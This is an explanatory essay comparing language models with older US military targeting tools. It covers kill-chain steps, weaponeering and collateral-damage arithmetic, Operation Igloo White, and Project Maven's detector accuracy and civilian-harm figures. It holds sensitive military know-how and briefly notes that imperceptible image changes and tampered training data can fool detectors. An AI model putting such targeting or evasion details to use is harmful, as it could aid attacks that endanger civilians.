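# Do language models differ in kind from older military targeting tools?

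## The kill chain and the question of a difference in kind

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and what to attack it with, then checking whether the attack worked. Armed forces have used software for this for decades, and since late 2024 the US military has added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. People who study the subject disagree about how significant this addition is. Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, treats the language model as a late, minor addition to targeting systems that were already in use. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that software agents built on language models take over interpretation and initiative from people.

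### From finding to assessing

"Kill chain" is the military's own term for the steps between finding something and destroying it. Baker found no use of the phrase before the 1990s, though the idea is much older. In the Second World War the American version had four steps: find, fix, fight, and finish. By the 1990s the Air Force had expanded it to the six steps that US forces use now. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, describes them in detail.

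Suppose a truck-mounted radar switches on during an air campaign. To *find* it, a sensor, such as an aircraft's warning receiver, has to pick up a signal that deserves a closer look. To *fix* it, the staff point more sensors at the spot until they can identify the object and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. They *track* it in case it drives away; if they lose it, they have to fix it again and possibly find it again. In the fourth step, called *target*, they check the radar against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the register of protected places, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a decision. To *engage* it, they send the order and carry out the attack. They then *assess* the damage and, if necessary, recommend another strike.

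Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely on sensors, while targeting and engaging require labor, forces and decisions. A tool that speeds up finding therefore gives people more candidates to decide on at the fourth step, targeting.

The truck is a case of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that arise, or that the staff confirm, during current operations, usually within the 24 hours of the day's plan. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff knew about and planned for in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes the two by whether there was time to put the target in the plan, not by whether the target moves. Some targets have features of both, because the staff plan the attack and then wait for the target to appear. The same general standards of intelligence apply to both kinds, although the Joint Chiefs accept that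 a dynamic target may get a less detailed description before the strike.

### One planned strike

A deliberate strike involves many more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out how Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* divides the process into six stages, handled by the commander, intelligence staff, weaponeer, lawyer, planners and operations staff. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.) One example of a target is an early-warning radar site, which detects distant aircraft and alerts the missile batteries behind it.

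The commander starts with a goal rather than the radar, and asks for options. The goal might be to get bombers across the coast before the defenders can react.

The intelligence staff turn that goal into specific candidate targets by studying the air defenses as a system of radars, missile sites, airfields and command links, and working out which parts the rest depend on. They then create an electronic folder on the radar site that records its location, function, most important elements and exact aimpoints. This folder is the core of the target package, the file that describes a proposed target and supports the decision to strike it. If the site has a high risk of being misidentified, or may also serve civilians, the commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet it. The commander does not have to request vetting or follow an unfavorable answer. However, a board or similar body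 must validate every candidate by confirming that it complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when force is permissible.

The same staff keep the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools, hospitals and embassies. A Joint Staff briefing from November 2009, which Manes (2010) submitted to a US court in *Declaration of Jonathan Manes*, also classes facilities of unknown function as no-strike objects. These would include a shed next to the radar that the analysts can't explain.

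The weaponeer then works out what type of munition, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants. Weaponeering software takes in the target's size, shape and hardness, the level of damage required, and details such as the aircraft's altitude and the bomb's angle of fall. It predicts how well a given weapon will work, or how many the attackers need. Each option also needs a collateral damage estimate, a standard calculation of the likely harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects. The 2009 briefing reduces this to five questions. Can I identify the object? Are there protected people or objects within the weapon's reach? Could another weapon or method spare them? If not, how many civilians do I expect to be killed or injured? Is that excessive relative to the military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

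Software can help a good deal with the middle three. The last is a different sort of question, and the Joint Chiefs say it can't be decided on casualty figures alone.

A judge advocate, a uniformed military lawyer, reviews the choice of target and forces and tells the commander what legal problems the strike raises. Planners then fit the strike on the radar into a larger plan. The draft list may hold more targets than there are aircraft to hit them, so they estimate where the resources run out. They also decide the order of the attacks, since it may make sense to blind the radar before approaching the missile batteries. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, normally based on a briefing that summarizes the plan.

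The operations staff turn the approved plan into an air tasking order, which lists what each unit will fly and when. At least five such orders are usually in progress at once, from one under assessment to one covering operations 72 hours or more ahead. The kill chain applies again on the day of the attack, when sensors confirm the radar's location and identity, and someone calls off the attack if the radar is no longer a lawful target. Joshi's sequence shows that "AI in targeting" covers many separate jobs, though in practice several stages run at once and work returns to earlier stages.

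### Four kinds of tool

A targeting tool is any software that helps people find, check or rank targets, or plan attacks on them, but does not itself release a weapon. The strike on the radar site involves, or could involve, four kinds.

Calculating software, such as the weaponeer's program, takes numbers from people or databases and applies formulas and tables that people wrote. An image detector is a computer-vision model trained on labeled pictures to mark objects of set types, such as vehicles or radars, and to give each mark a score. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and answers open requests in ordinary language. It could summarize forty reports on the site or draft the paragraph that explains why the site matters.

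A language-model agent goes further. Davidovic describes a model that works out what the operator wants, plans the steps, calls on other tools such as databases or sensors, checks the results and repeats the process until it meets the goal. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. But the US defense department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

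Much of the software that analyzes imagery is AI, and was before language models reached the targeting staff, so a line between ordinary software and AI would not separate language models from all the older tools. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to get computers to watch drone video. It led to today's Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) dates machine vision in the US targeting cycle to 2021 and calls language models relative latecomers. Davidovic, who thinks language-model agents are a break with the past, also grants that AI tools such as target recognition software have been on the battlefield for decades. A finding that "AI" helped to pick a target could therefore mean that a detector put a box around a truck, or that a chatbot wrote the case for bombing it.

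"Decision support", the military's preferred label, is no more precise, because the Joint Chiefs already applied it in 2018 to the databases and weaponeering programs of the time.

### Four questions to ask of a tool

A better way to sort the tools is by the work each one does. The following four questions identify what the two camps disagree about, though they don't come from any manual or treaty.

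1. Is the tool asked a fixed question or an open one?
2. Does it return a measurement, a label or a judgment?
3. Can a reviewer check the output against its sources in the time available?
4. Can anyone state its error rate in advance, for the conditions of use?

The first two bear on whether a tool differs in degree, by doing the same job faster or on a larger scale, or in function, by doing a job that a person did before. "How many of these bombs give an even chance of wrecking this antenna?" is a fixed question with a number as its answer. "Is there a radar in this picture?" is also fixed, and its answer is a label with a score. "Which of these sites should we hit first, and why?" is an open question that, until recently, went to an officer. Any useful answer to it is a judgment, because it has to weigh things that nobody listed beforehand.

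Whether a language model differs in kind from older targeting tools depends on how it is used. Retrieving the date of the latest photograph of a site is a clerical task, and a reviewer can check the result by looking at the photograph. But if the same model is asked whether the site is still active, its answer depends on which reports it treats as reliable.

Whether a person can check a system's output depends on access and time. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a system that pulls weather data directly from another machine, whose user may not know how good the data are or whether a forecaster ever looked at them. Time is also limited when targets are struck quickly. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces in the Iran war used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's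 *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say* confirmed the document. Those figures average about one target every three minutes. Each reviewer may have had more than three minutes, since staffs work in parallel and deliberate targeting prepares files beforehand. Still, the assurance that a person can check the output is empty until someone says how long the check takes.

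Even a thorough check of a tool's output against its sources catches only the tool's misreadings, not errors in the sources themselves. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Baker, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military facility, so anyone who compared the target file with that database would have found that they agreed.

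The error-rate question is the hardest of the four to answer. For the weaponeer's program, testers can draw on weapons tests. For an image detector, they can count mistakes on pictures whose contents they already know, though a score from open desert may be a poor guide to how well the detector finds the same radar under snow or netting. The Joint Chiefs similarly warn that their own effectiveness estimates hold for one set of circumstances and may shift with small changes. Error rates are harder still to measure for an open question, because the testers must first agree on what the right answer would have been, and experienced analysts may disagree about that.

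### Supporting, controlling and what lies between

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the planning of air attacks on Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, offers a simpler test. In an interview with Task & Purpose, he distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He cares whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force."

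The distinction rules out a weapon that detects movement and fires without anyone's approval, but allows all four kinds of tool as long as a person decides on the strike. That is also its weakness, because it puts the weaponeer's calculator and a language-model agent in the same category.

Suppose the staff have 300 candidate sites, and software puts 20 at the top of the screen with a paragraph on each. The commander approves twelve and rejects eight. A human makes every decision, so by Deptula's test the software only supports the process. Yet nobody looks at the other 280 sites. And if the paragraph on an approved radar site leaves out a report that a clinic has opened beside it, the commander approves the strike without knowing about the clinic. The example is realistic. Klare writes that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran war to identify top-priority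 targets and help choose the weapons.

A fair reply is that commanders have never seen everything. Retired Army Gen. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his people often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Intelligence officers have always chosen what goes into the briefing, and some have chosen badly. Filtering is not new, but a language model may change who or what does it, and whether the commander can cross-examine it. An analyst who drops a site from the list can explain why, and is accountable for the explanation.

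Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, makes the concern harder to dismiss because he starts from Deptula's position. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he says that analysts, lawyers and commanders still do their jobs and that no system decides on its own. But he warns that operators may come to "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it." He presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens. If he is right, a commander could keep full authority over every strike but exercise less judgment than before.

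## What older targeting software computes

Armed forces relied on software to prepare strikes long before any of it learned from examples. For a strike like the one on the early-warning radar, the staff had four main aids: programs for viewing and measuring images, databases of places, weaponeering programs and the collateral damage estimate. People wrote the rules in all four, so a reader can trace how each turns its inputs into outputs and see where a person has to take over.

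### Measuring pictures

An analyst loads satellite or aerial photographs of the radar site, and the software matches points in the pictures to points on the ground. Its output is geometric. The analyst traces the outline of the site, marks an aimpoint on the antenna, and reads off the aimpoint's coordinates and its distance to the nearest house.

The accuracy of those numbers depends on the images used. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US military's instruction on protected places and civilian harm, ranks sources of coordinates. Stereo imagery comes first, because two photographs from different angles give height as well as position. Base images with a resolution of five or ten meters are too coarse for automated collateral damage tools. The images used for an estimate should also be no more than 90 days old, though the commander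 can extend that to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target.

The software can measure a building as 20 meters by 12, but an analyst has to work out whether it is a barracks or a kindergarten. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to count every structure near the target, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building with no roof. A trained imagery analyst makes that judgment "if time permits."

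### Looking up a place

In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency ran the Modernized Integrated Database, the authoritative US record of protected places. The database also held military sites. Each record has an identification number, a name, coordinates and a five-digit code for the place's function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a grammar or secondary school.

The software mostly filters and sorts, and calculates very little. A search of one country for all the codes that mark protected places produces a first draft of the no-strike list, which the staff can lay over a map. Whenever that list or the target list changes, they check for places that appear on both.

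The agency also checks the records for errors such as coordinates that mark the city center instead of the building, two numbers for one site, or the wrong function code. A wrong code is especially hard to notice from search results, because a search for 49610, the code for schools, leaves out any school that someone filed as a barracks.

The analyst who estimates civilian harm must also check the imagery for protected places that the list omits. But the 90-day limit applies only to imagery, and the Joint Chiefs note that it sets no schedule for updating database records. Outdated records have led to strikes on the wrong building, as when NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An earlier edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), also warns commands that records may be less detailed for countries outside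 the intelligence priorities.

The database also stores people's decisions. If an enemy keeps weapons in a school, the school can lose its protection. Once a person decides that it has, the staff add a second record with a military code and leave the original school code in place. The command has the option of striking the school for as long as the second code remains.

### Choosing the bomb

Weaponeering programs do more arithmetic. Suppose a bomb's misses scatter around the aimpoint equally in every direction, along a bell curve. Weaponeers summarize the scatter in one number, the circular error probable or CEP, which is the radius of the circle that half the bombs fall inside. The chance that a single bomb lands within a distance R of the aimpoint is then:

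P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. Suppose a bomb wrecks the radar antenna if it lands within 15 meters, and the CEP is 10 meters. The exponent is then 15/10 squared, or 2.25. One half to the power of 2.25 is about 0.21, which leaves a 79% chance that the bomb lands close enough.

If the staff send two bombs and the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is 0.21 times 0.21, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. A third bomb raises it to 99%. People have to decide whether one bomb's 79% chance of success is good enough, or whether a second bomb is worth the extra aircraft and the extra danger to anyone nearby.

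Real programs replace the sharp 15-meter limit with damage that tapers off with distance, and they use much better data. The armed services' Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness compiles that data from weapons tests, combat observations and physics models. Anyone can still check the basic arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

The calculation assumes that bombs miss independently, but two bombs with the same wrong coordinates miss together. Suppose the listed position is 40 meters from the real antenna. The program would still show 79%, but a bomb would now have to miss its aimpoint by at least 25 meters to land within 15 meters of the antenna. The chance of that is 0.5 to the power of 6.25, or 1.3%, and most bombs that stray so far would go in the wrong direction anyway.

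The Joint Chiefs allow for ordinary errors of position in their collateral damage tables. They take the radius that 90% of the weapons fall inside, and the radius around the listed coordinates that contains the true target 90% of the time. They square both, add them and take the square root. If half the bombs fall within 10 meters of the aim point (a CEP of 10 meters), 90% fall within about 18 meters. If the true target is within 8 meters of the listed coordinates 90% of the time, the combined radius is about 20 meters.

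That covers small errors of measurement, but not cases where the staff have accurate coordinates for the wrong building. The calculation uses only a distance and a scatter, so the result is the same whether the building holds a radar or a school.

### Five levels of collateral damage

To estimate collateral damage, an analyst first looks up the weapon in reference tables, which list the radius within which the risk of harm exceeds a set threshold. The radius already accounts for delivery and position errors. The analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target and looks for protected people or objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually shrink the circle.

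Suppose some homes stand near the radar. At Level 1, the circle is large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and it includes the homes. At Level 2, the analyst allows only precision-guided weapons. At Level 3, the analyst picks a particular warhead and fuze. At all three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform.

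Level 4 changes the threshold as well as the weapon, and a "low" there is less reassuring than a "low" at Level 1. The bomb must normally burst underground or inside the target, which absorbs the fragments, and the analyst assumes that nearby civilians are indoors. The test is whether the blast has less than a 1% chance of damaging their building's structure. The Joint Chiefs concede that walls and windows give varying protection, and that nobody has characterized the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops have seen it cause significant harm.

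If the homes are still inside the circle, the analyst moves to Level 5 and estimates casualties:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For example, an apartment block 100 feet long, 50 feet wide and two stories high has 10,000 square feet of floor. The analyst judges that a quarter of it lies within the radius, so 2,500 square feet count. If there are 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.2 by day (both figures are invented), the estimate is 10 casualties at night and 3 by day.

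That assumes a casualty factor of 1, which applies if any part of the block is in the inner half of the circle. If the block touches only the outer half, the factor is 0.25 and the night estimate drops to 3 after rounding up. Because there is no factor between 0.25 and 1, moving the line between the halves by a few feet can change the estimate more than threefold. This is one reason the Joint Chiefs forbid anyone to present the result as a precise "casualty count."

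The method is deliberately simple, and analysts can apply it with or without software. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) schedules about 40 hours of training over five days, including 12 hours of practical exercises.

The estimation method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as drivers and pedestrians, and secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022) lists both omissions among the method's most important limitations. Huntley, a former Navy lawyer who advised a cell that ran airstrikes, mostly at short notice, adds that troops calling for a strike in self-defense often need no formal estimate, though the law still requires them to weigh the harm to civilians. A trained person on the ground may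 make a quicker "field" estimate, usually a spoken one.

The largest gap comes before the first circle is drawn, when someone must positively identify the target. Without that identification, the process stops. The collateral damage analyst doesn't make it, but only confirms that someone has. A flawless calculation would not have prevented most collateral damage incidents because, as the Joint Chiefs report in a footnote, they result from misidentified targets.

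### How the number chooses the approver

Under the 2015 rules, the casualty estimate also determined who could approve the strike. Each operation's rules of engagement set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. The president or the defense secretary chose this cutoff, or the regional commander did if they gave no guidance.

In the apartment block example, suppose policy sets the cutoff at 5. The daytime estimate of 3 is below it and the night estimate of 10 is above it, so the call is "5 Low" with the restriction "day attack only." A commander in the region may be able to approve that. If the cutoff is 2, both estimates exceed it, and the call for the same bomb and building becomes "5 High." The decision then goes to the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

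Some strikes go to a higher commander even when the estimate is low, for instance if the weapon's effects might cross a border or release a toxic plume. The Joint Chiefs also say that other factors may outweigh the estimate, and that nobody should use the method as the sole reason not to strike a lawful target. Similarly, CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine center, presents its method as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework."

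Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cutoff from doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous and that it regularly updates the method. Holewinski has a point, because someone has to choose a number before it can go into the rules, though a fixed cutoff can also look like permission to harm up to that many civilians. The instruction has had several later editions, and the latest one cited in the 2026 syllabus is from July 2024, so the current approval rules may differ in other ways too.

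### Operation Igloo White

All of these aids start from a target that someone has already proposed. Operation Igloo White, a US program in the Vietnam War, instead used computers to find targets. Kevin Baker's essay in Artificial Bureaucracy treats it as a forerunner of Maven. In the late 1960s, North Vietnam was trucking supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where jungle hid the trucks from the air. The United States scattered some 20,000 sensors along the trail to detect sound and ground vibration. The program cost about a billion dollars a year.

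Aircraft picked up the sensors' signals and relayed them to an American base at Nakhon Phanom, Thailand. IBM 360 computers there used the signals to predict a convoy's position, and strike aircraft headed for it.

In principle, predicting a target's position from sensor readings takes little mathematics. If two sensors a kilometer apart react four minutes apart, something is moving at 15 kilometers an hour, and in 20 minutes it should be five kilometers farther on. But the calculation works for anything that sets off the sensors in order, and vibration alone could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart.

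The North Vietnamese fooled American sensors by playing recordings of truck engines and herding animals past them. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees to set off the detectors for chemical traces. The software's arithmetic was correct, but because the signals were false, it produced coordinates where there was no convoy.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. Bernard Nalty, an Air Force historian, later called the casualty figures "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics." According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. That alone doesn't prove that kills were invented, since crews can repair damaged trucks and new ones can arrive from abroad. But daytime reconnaissance flights also failed to find the wrecks.

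Baker's evidence suggests that the Air Force had outside checks on the system's performance but was unwilling to let them overrule its own count. The CIA's estimate and the reconnaissance flights were both such checks, and both pointed to the same problem. Baker's own conclusion is slightly different. He argues that the system's output was the only measure of its performance and that no outsider had the standing to challenge it.

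### The four questions applied

Put to these tools, the four questions from the previous section get fairly clear answers.

| Tool | Fixed or open question? | What comes out | Can a reviewer check it in time? | Is the error rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image measurement | Fixed | Measurement | Yes, by measuring again | Yes, for position |
| Target database | Fixed | Stored label | Only by going back to the evidence | Not for wrong or outdated labels |
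| Weaponeering | Fixed | Probability | Yes, by hand | Yes, within tested conditions |
| Collateral damage estimate | Fixed | "Low" or "high," sometimes a casualty figure | The arithmetic, yes; who is in the building, often not | Partly |
| Igloo White | Fixed | Predicted position | Not from the signals alone | No reliable figure |

None of the tools accepts an open question such as "Why should we strike this site?" The collateral damage method comes closest, because its last step is to judge whether the harm would be excessive, but the commander makes that judgment.

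The database is an awkward case because some of its output is judgment that looks like fact. An analyst chose the code for "school" or "barracks" at some earlier date, perhaps on thin evidence, and a search returns it in the same form as a coordinate. So older software could already present an interpretation as data, though a person had done the interpreting.

Fixed rules make errors easier to trace. A reviewer who doubts the estimate of 10 casualties in the apartment block can check the inputs one at a time: the floor area, the share inside the circle, the density and the casualty factor. Checking the first two against a photograph takes minutes. The density is harder to check because it depends on local habits, and a holiday or an influx of refugees can make it badly wrong.

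Weapons tests also cannot give an error rate for the casualty estimates. That requires comparing each forecast with the number of civilians the strike actually killed or injured. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the method in this way. Commanders hold back from strikes for no good reason if the estimates are too high, and approve strikes that will kill more people than they expect if the estimates are too low.

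## Image detectors trained on data

Unlike the older programs, which apply rules that people wrote, an image detector searches pictures for possible targets using a rule that a computer worked out from examples. Engineers had tried to automate that search before. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls the target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s brittle because changes in weather, lighting or terrain disrupted it. She used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial imagery for the US government.

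### Learning from labeled pictures

To train a detector for truck-mounted missile launchers, for example, a team goes through thousands of aerial pictures and draws a labeled box around every launcher. The team also includes pictures of similar-looking things, such as fuel tankers and cranes, so that the detector learns to ignore them. Pierson says these negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones.

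The detector is a neural network, a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, so the boxes it draws are random too. For each training picture, a program measures how far the detector's boxes and labels are from the ones people drew, then changes each number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the detector finds most of the launchers in the training pictures. The developers then test it on labeled pictures they left out of training, because doing well on familiar pictures doesn't show that it will work on new ones.

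An image detector's rule comes from training rather than from a programmer, and people can't simply read it off the detector's numbers. Redoing the arithmetic in a weaponeering program can expose a bad input, but redoing a detector's arithmetic gives the same score again.

The rule depends on whatever set launchers apart in the training pictures. If most of the launchers stood on pale sand, the sand may raise the score, and the detector may miss a launcher under pine trees. Training sets therefore have to cover many altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions. Allen (2017) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people labeled more than 150,000 images by hand for Project Maven's first training sets, and that the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018.

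Enemies can also exploit the gap between training pictures and real scenes. Allen warns that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can reliably cause detection errors, and that tampering with the training pictures can build in errors from the start. Even without interference, a detector goes out of date. Pierson points out that "tank" may be specific enough for an intelligence report, but a targeting staff may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and armies keep modifying their vehicles. Developers have to retrain the detector to keep up, and each new version needs its own test.

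### Scores, thresholds and false alerts

The detector gives each box a score, usually between 0 and 1. People choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the software shows every box above it as an alert. An analyst then looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the alert.

Suppose images of a region show 10,000 objects, and 100 of them are launchers. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects. That produces 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, so only about 31% of the 288 alerts are correct.

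The same detector classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. But a program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the objects aren't launchers. Overall accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector when targets are rare.

With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alerts but misses more launchers. In the second row of the table, it finds 70% of the launchers and flags 0.2% of everything else. The third row uses the original threshold, but the region has only 10 launchers. All the figures are invented.

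| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Launchers missed | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, original threshold | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% |
| 100 launchers, higher threshold | 70 | 20 | 30 | 78% |
| 10 launchers, original threshold | 9 | 200 | 1 | 4% |

The third case matters most for a military that moves from a battlefield with many launchers to a country with few. Almost every alert from the same detector will then be false.

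Even a detector with many false alerts can save a lot of work. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each object needs about two and a half hours to review 288 alerts, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000 objects. If the analyst wrongly confirms one false alert in 20, about 10 false alerts go forward along with the 90 real launchers. The benefit shrinks if the analyst tends to trust the machine, which is called automation bias. The analyst also never sees the 10 launchers that the detector missed.

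An analyst can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the object is a launcher only if someone has compared the detector's scores with the truth in similar conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental program that had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. According to Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data. Pierson adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

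### Project Maven from 2017 to 2023

By 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Allen writes that a team working around the clock could study only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and that nobody ever looked at most of the data. Much of the work consisted of tedious tasks, such as counting cars and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to automate some of this work. It began with six people, under Marine Col. Drew Cukor. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where no lives were at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous. Counting cars seemed to fit, although Allen noted at the time that the same video could help decide whether a person was a lawful target.

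The first detectors reached US forces in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, lists Iraq, Syria and Somalia as the first places they were used. It draws on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) says that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Still, more than half of the detections were wrong.

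Google had supplied some of the early algorithms. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms still supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Meanwhile, Palantir was building the platform that now displays the detections.

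Maven had reached more than 60 sites by 2018. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting, and the project started to train detectors on satellite photographs as well as drone video. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians, up to 267 in a day. NGA took over the imagery side of the project in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Less than six years after first trying Maven on a low-stakes task, the Pentagon was using it to help find targets.

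### Published accuracy figures

The earliest public accuracy figures come from the first weeks of use. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that, a few days into a trial in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week after the trial began, it was right about 80% of the time. The team had revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, because the new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that hadn't appeared in the training video.

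That is encouraging, since it suggests that developers can fix a mismatch quickly when they have local pictures and people to correct the mistakes. But the 80% applies to one area after tuning, and the same detector could do much worse in another area.

The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Bloomberg also reported that Maven's accuracy on tanks fell to about 30% in snow.

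| Date | Conditions | Detector | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video, Middle East, first days | About 60% | Not given |
| December 2017 | Same trial, after updates | About 80% | Not given |
| First generation of models | Unfamiliar terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Not given |
| 2024 | Objects in general | About 60% | 84% |
| 2024 | Tanks in snow | About 30% | Not given |

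The third row comes from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Somalia investigation.

Reports disagree about how terrain affects accuracy. The Bloomberg summary says that the training pictures emphasized deserts and that results drop elsewhere. But Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Both could be true, since deserts can look very different from one another, but the figures don't support a simple ranking of terrains.

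Such figures also don't separate missed targets from false alarms. "Correct 60% of the time" could mean that the detector found 60% of the tanks, or that 60% of its alerts were tanks. In the launcher example, those two numbers were 90% and 31%.

A detector that is less accurate than a person can find more targets because it can search more pictures. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly across a set of pictures, and analysts have time to study a tenth of the set. If they recognize 84% of the tanks they look at, they find 84. A detector that searches the whole set and recognizes 60% of the tanks finds 600, but it also produces an unknown number of false alerts that people have to sort out.

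The 2024 figures may well understate current detectors, but newer official statements mostly describe speed. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, as saying that Maven cut one targeting cell's timelines from hours to minutes during an exercise. Hvylya reports that by the time he retired in November 2025, NGA's detectors were working nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections. At that scale, even a 1% error rate would mean tens of millions of wrong detections, though most would never play a part in a decision to strike.

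NGA has also introduced model cards, standard documents that describe a model, and by 2025 it had accredited two models, according to MeriTalk. These steps are sensible, but outsiders can't tell how good an accredited model is without published error rates. Local training is also still necessary. ExecutiveGov reports that an Army division spent a week teaching its models to recognize the old vehicles used as targets on a firing range.

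### Civilian harm in Somalia

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection should protect civilians. Kraus writes that one member of the team claimed that ten Afghans killed by a US drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if Maven had reached drone cameras sooner. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tested the broader claim against records from Somalia.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The data are Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures:

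| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the remaining 19 of the 79 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. One-seventh of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with so few cases, the change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance.

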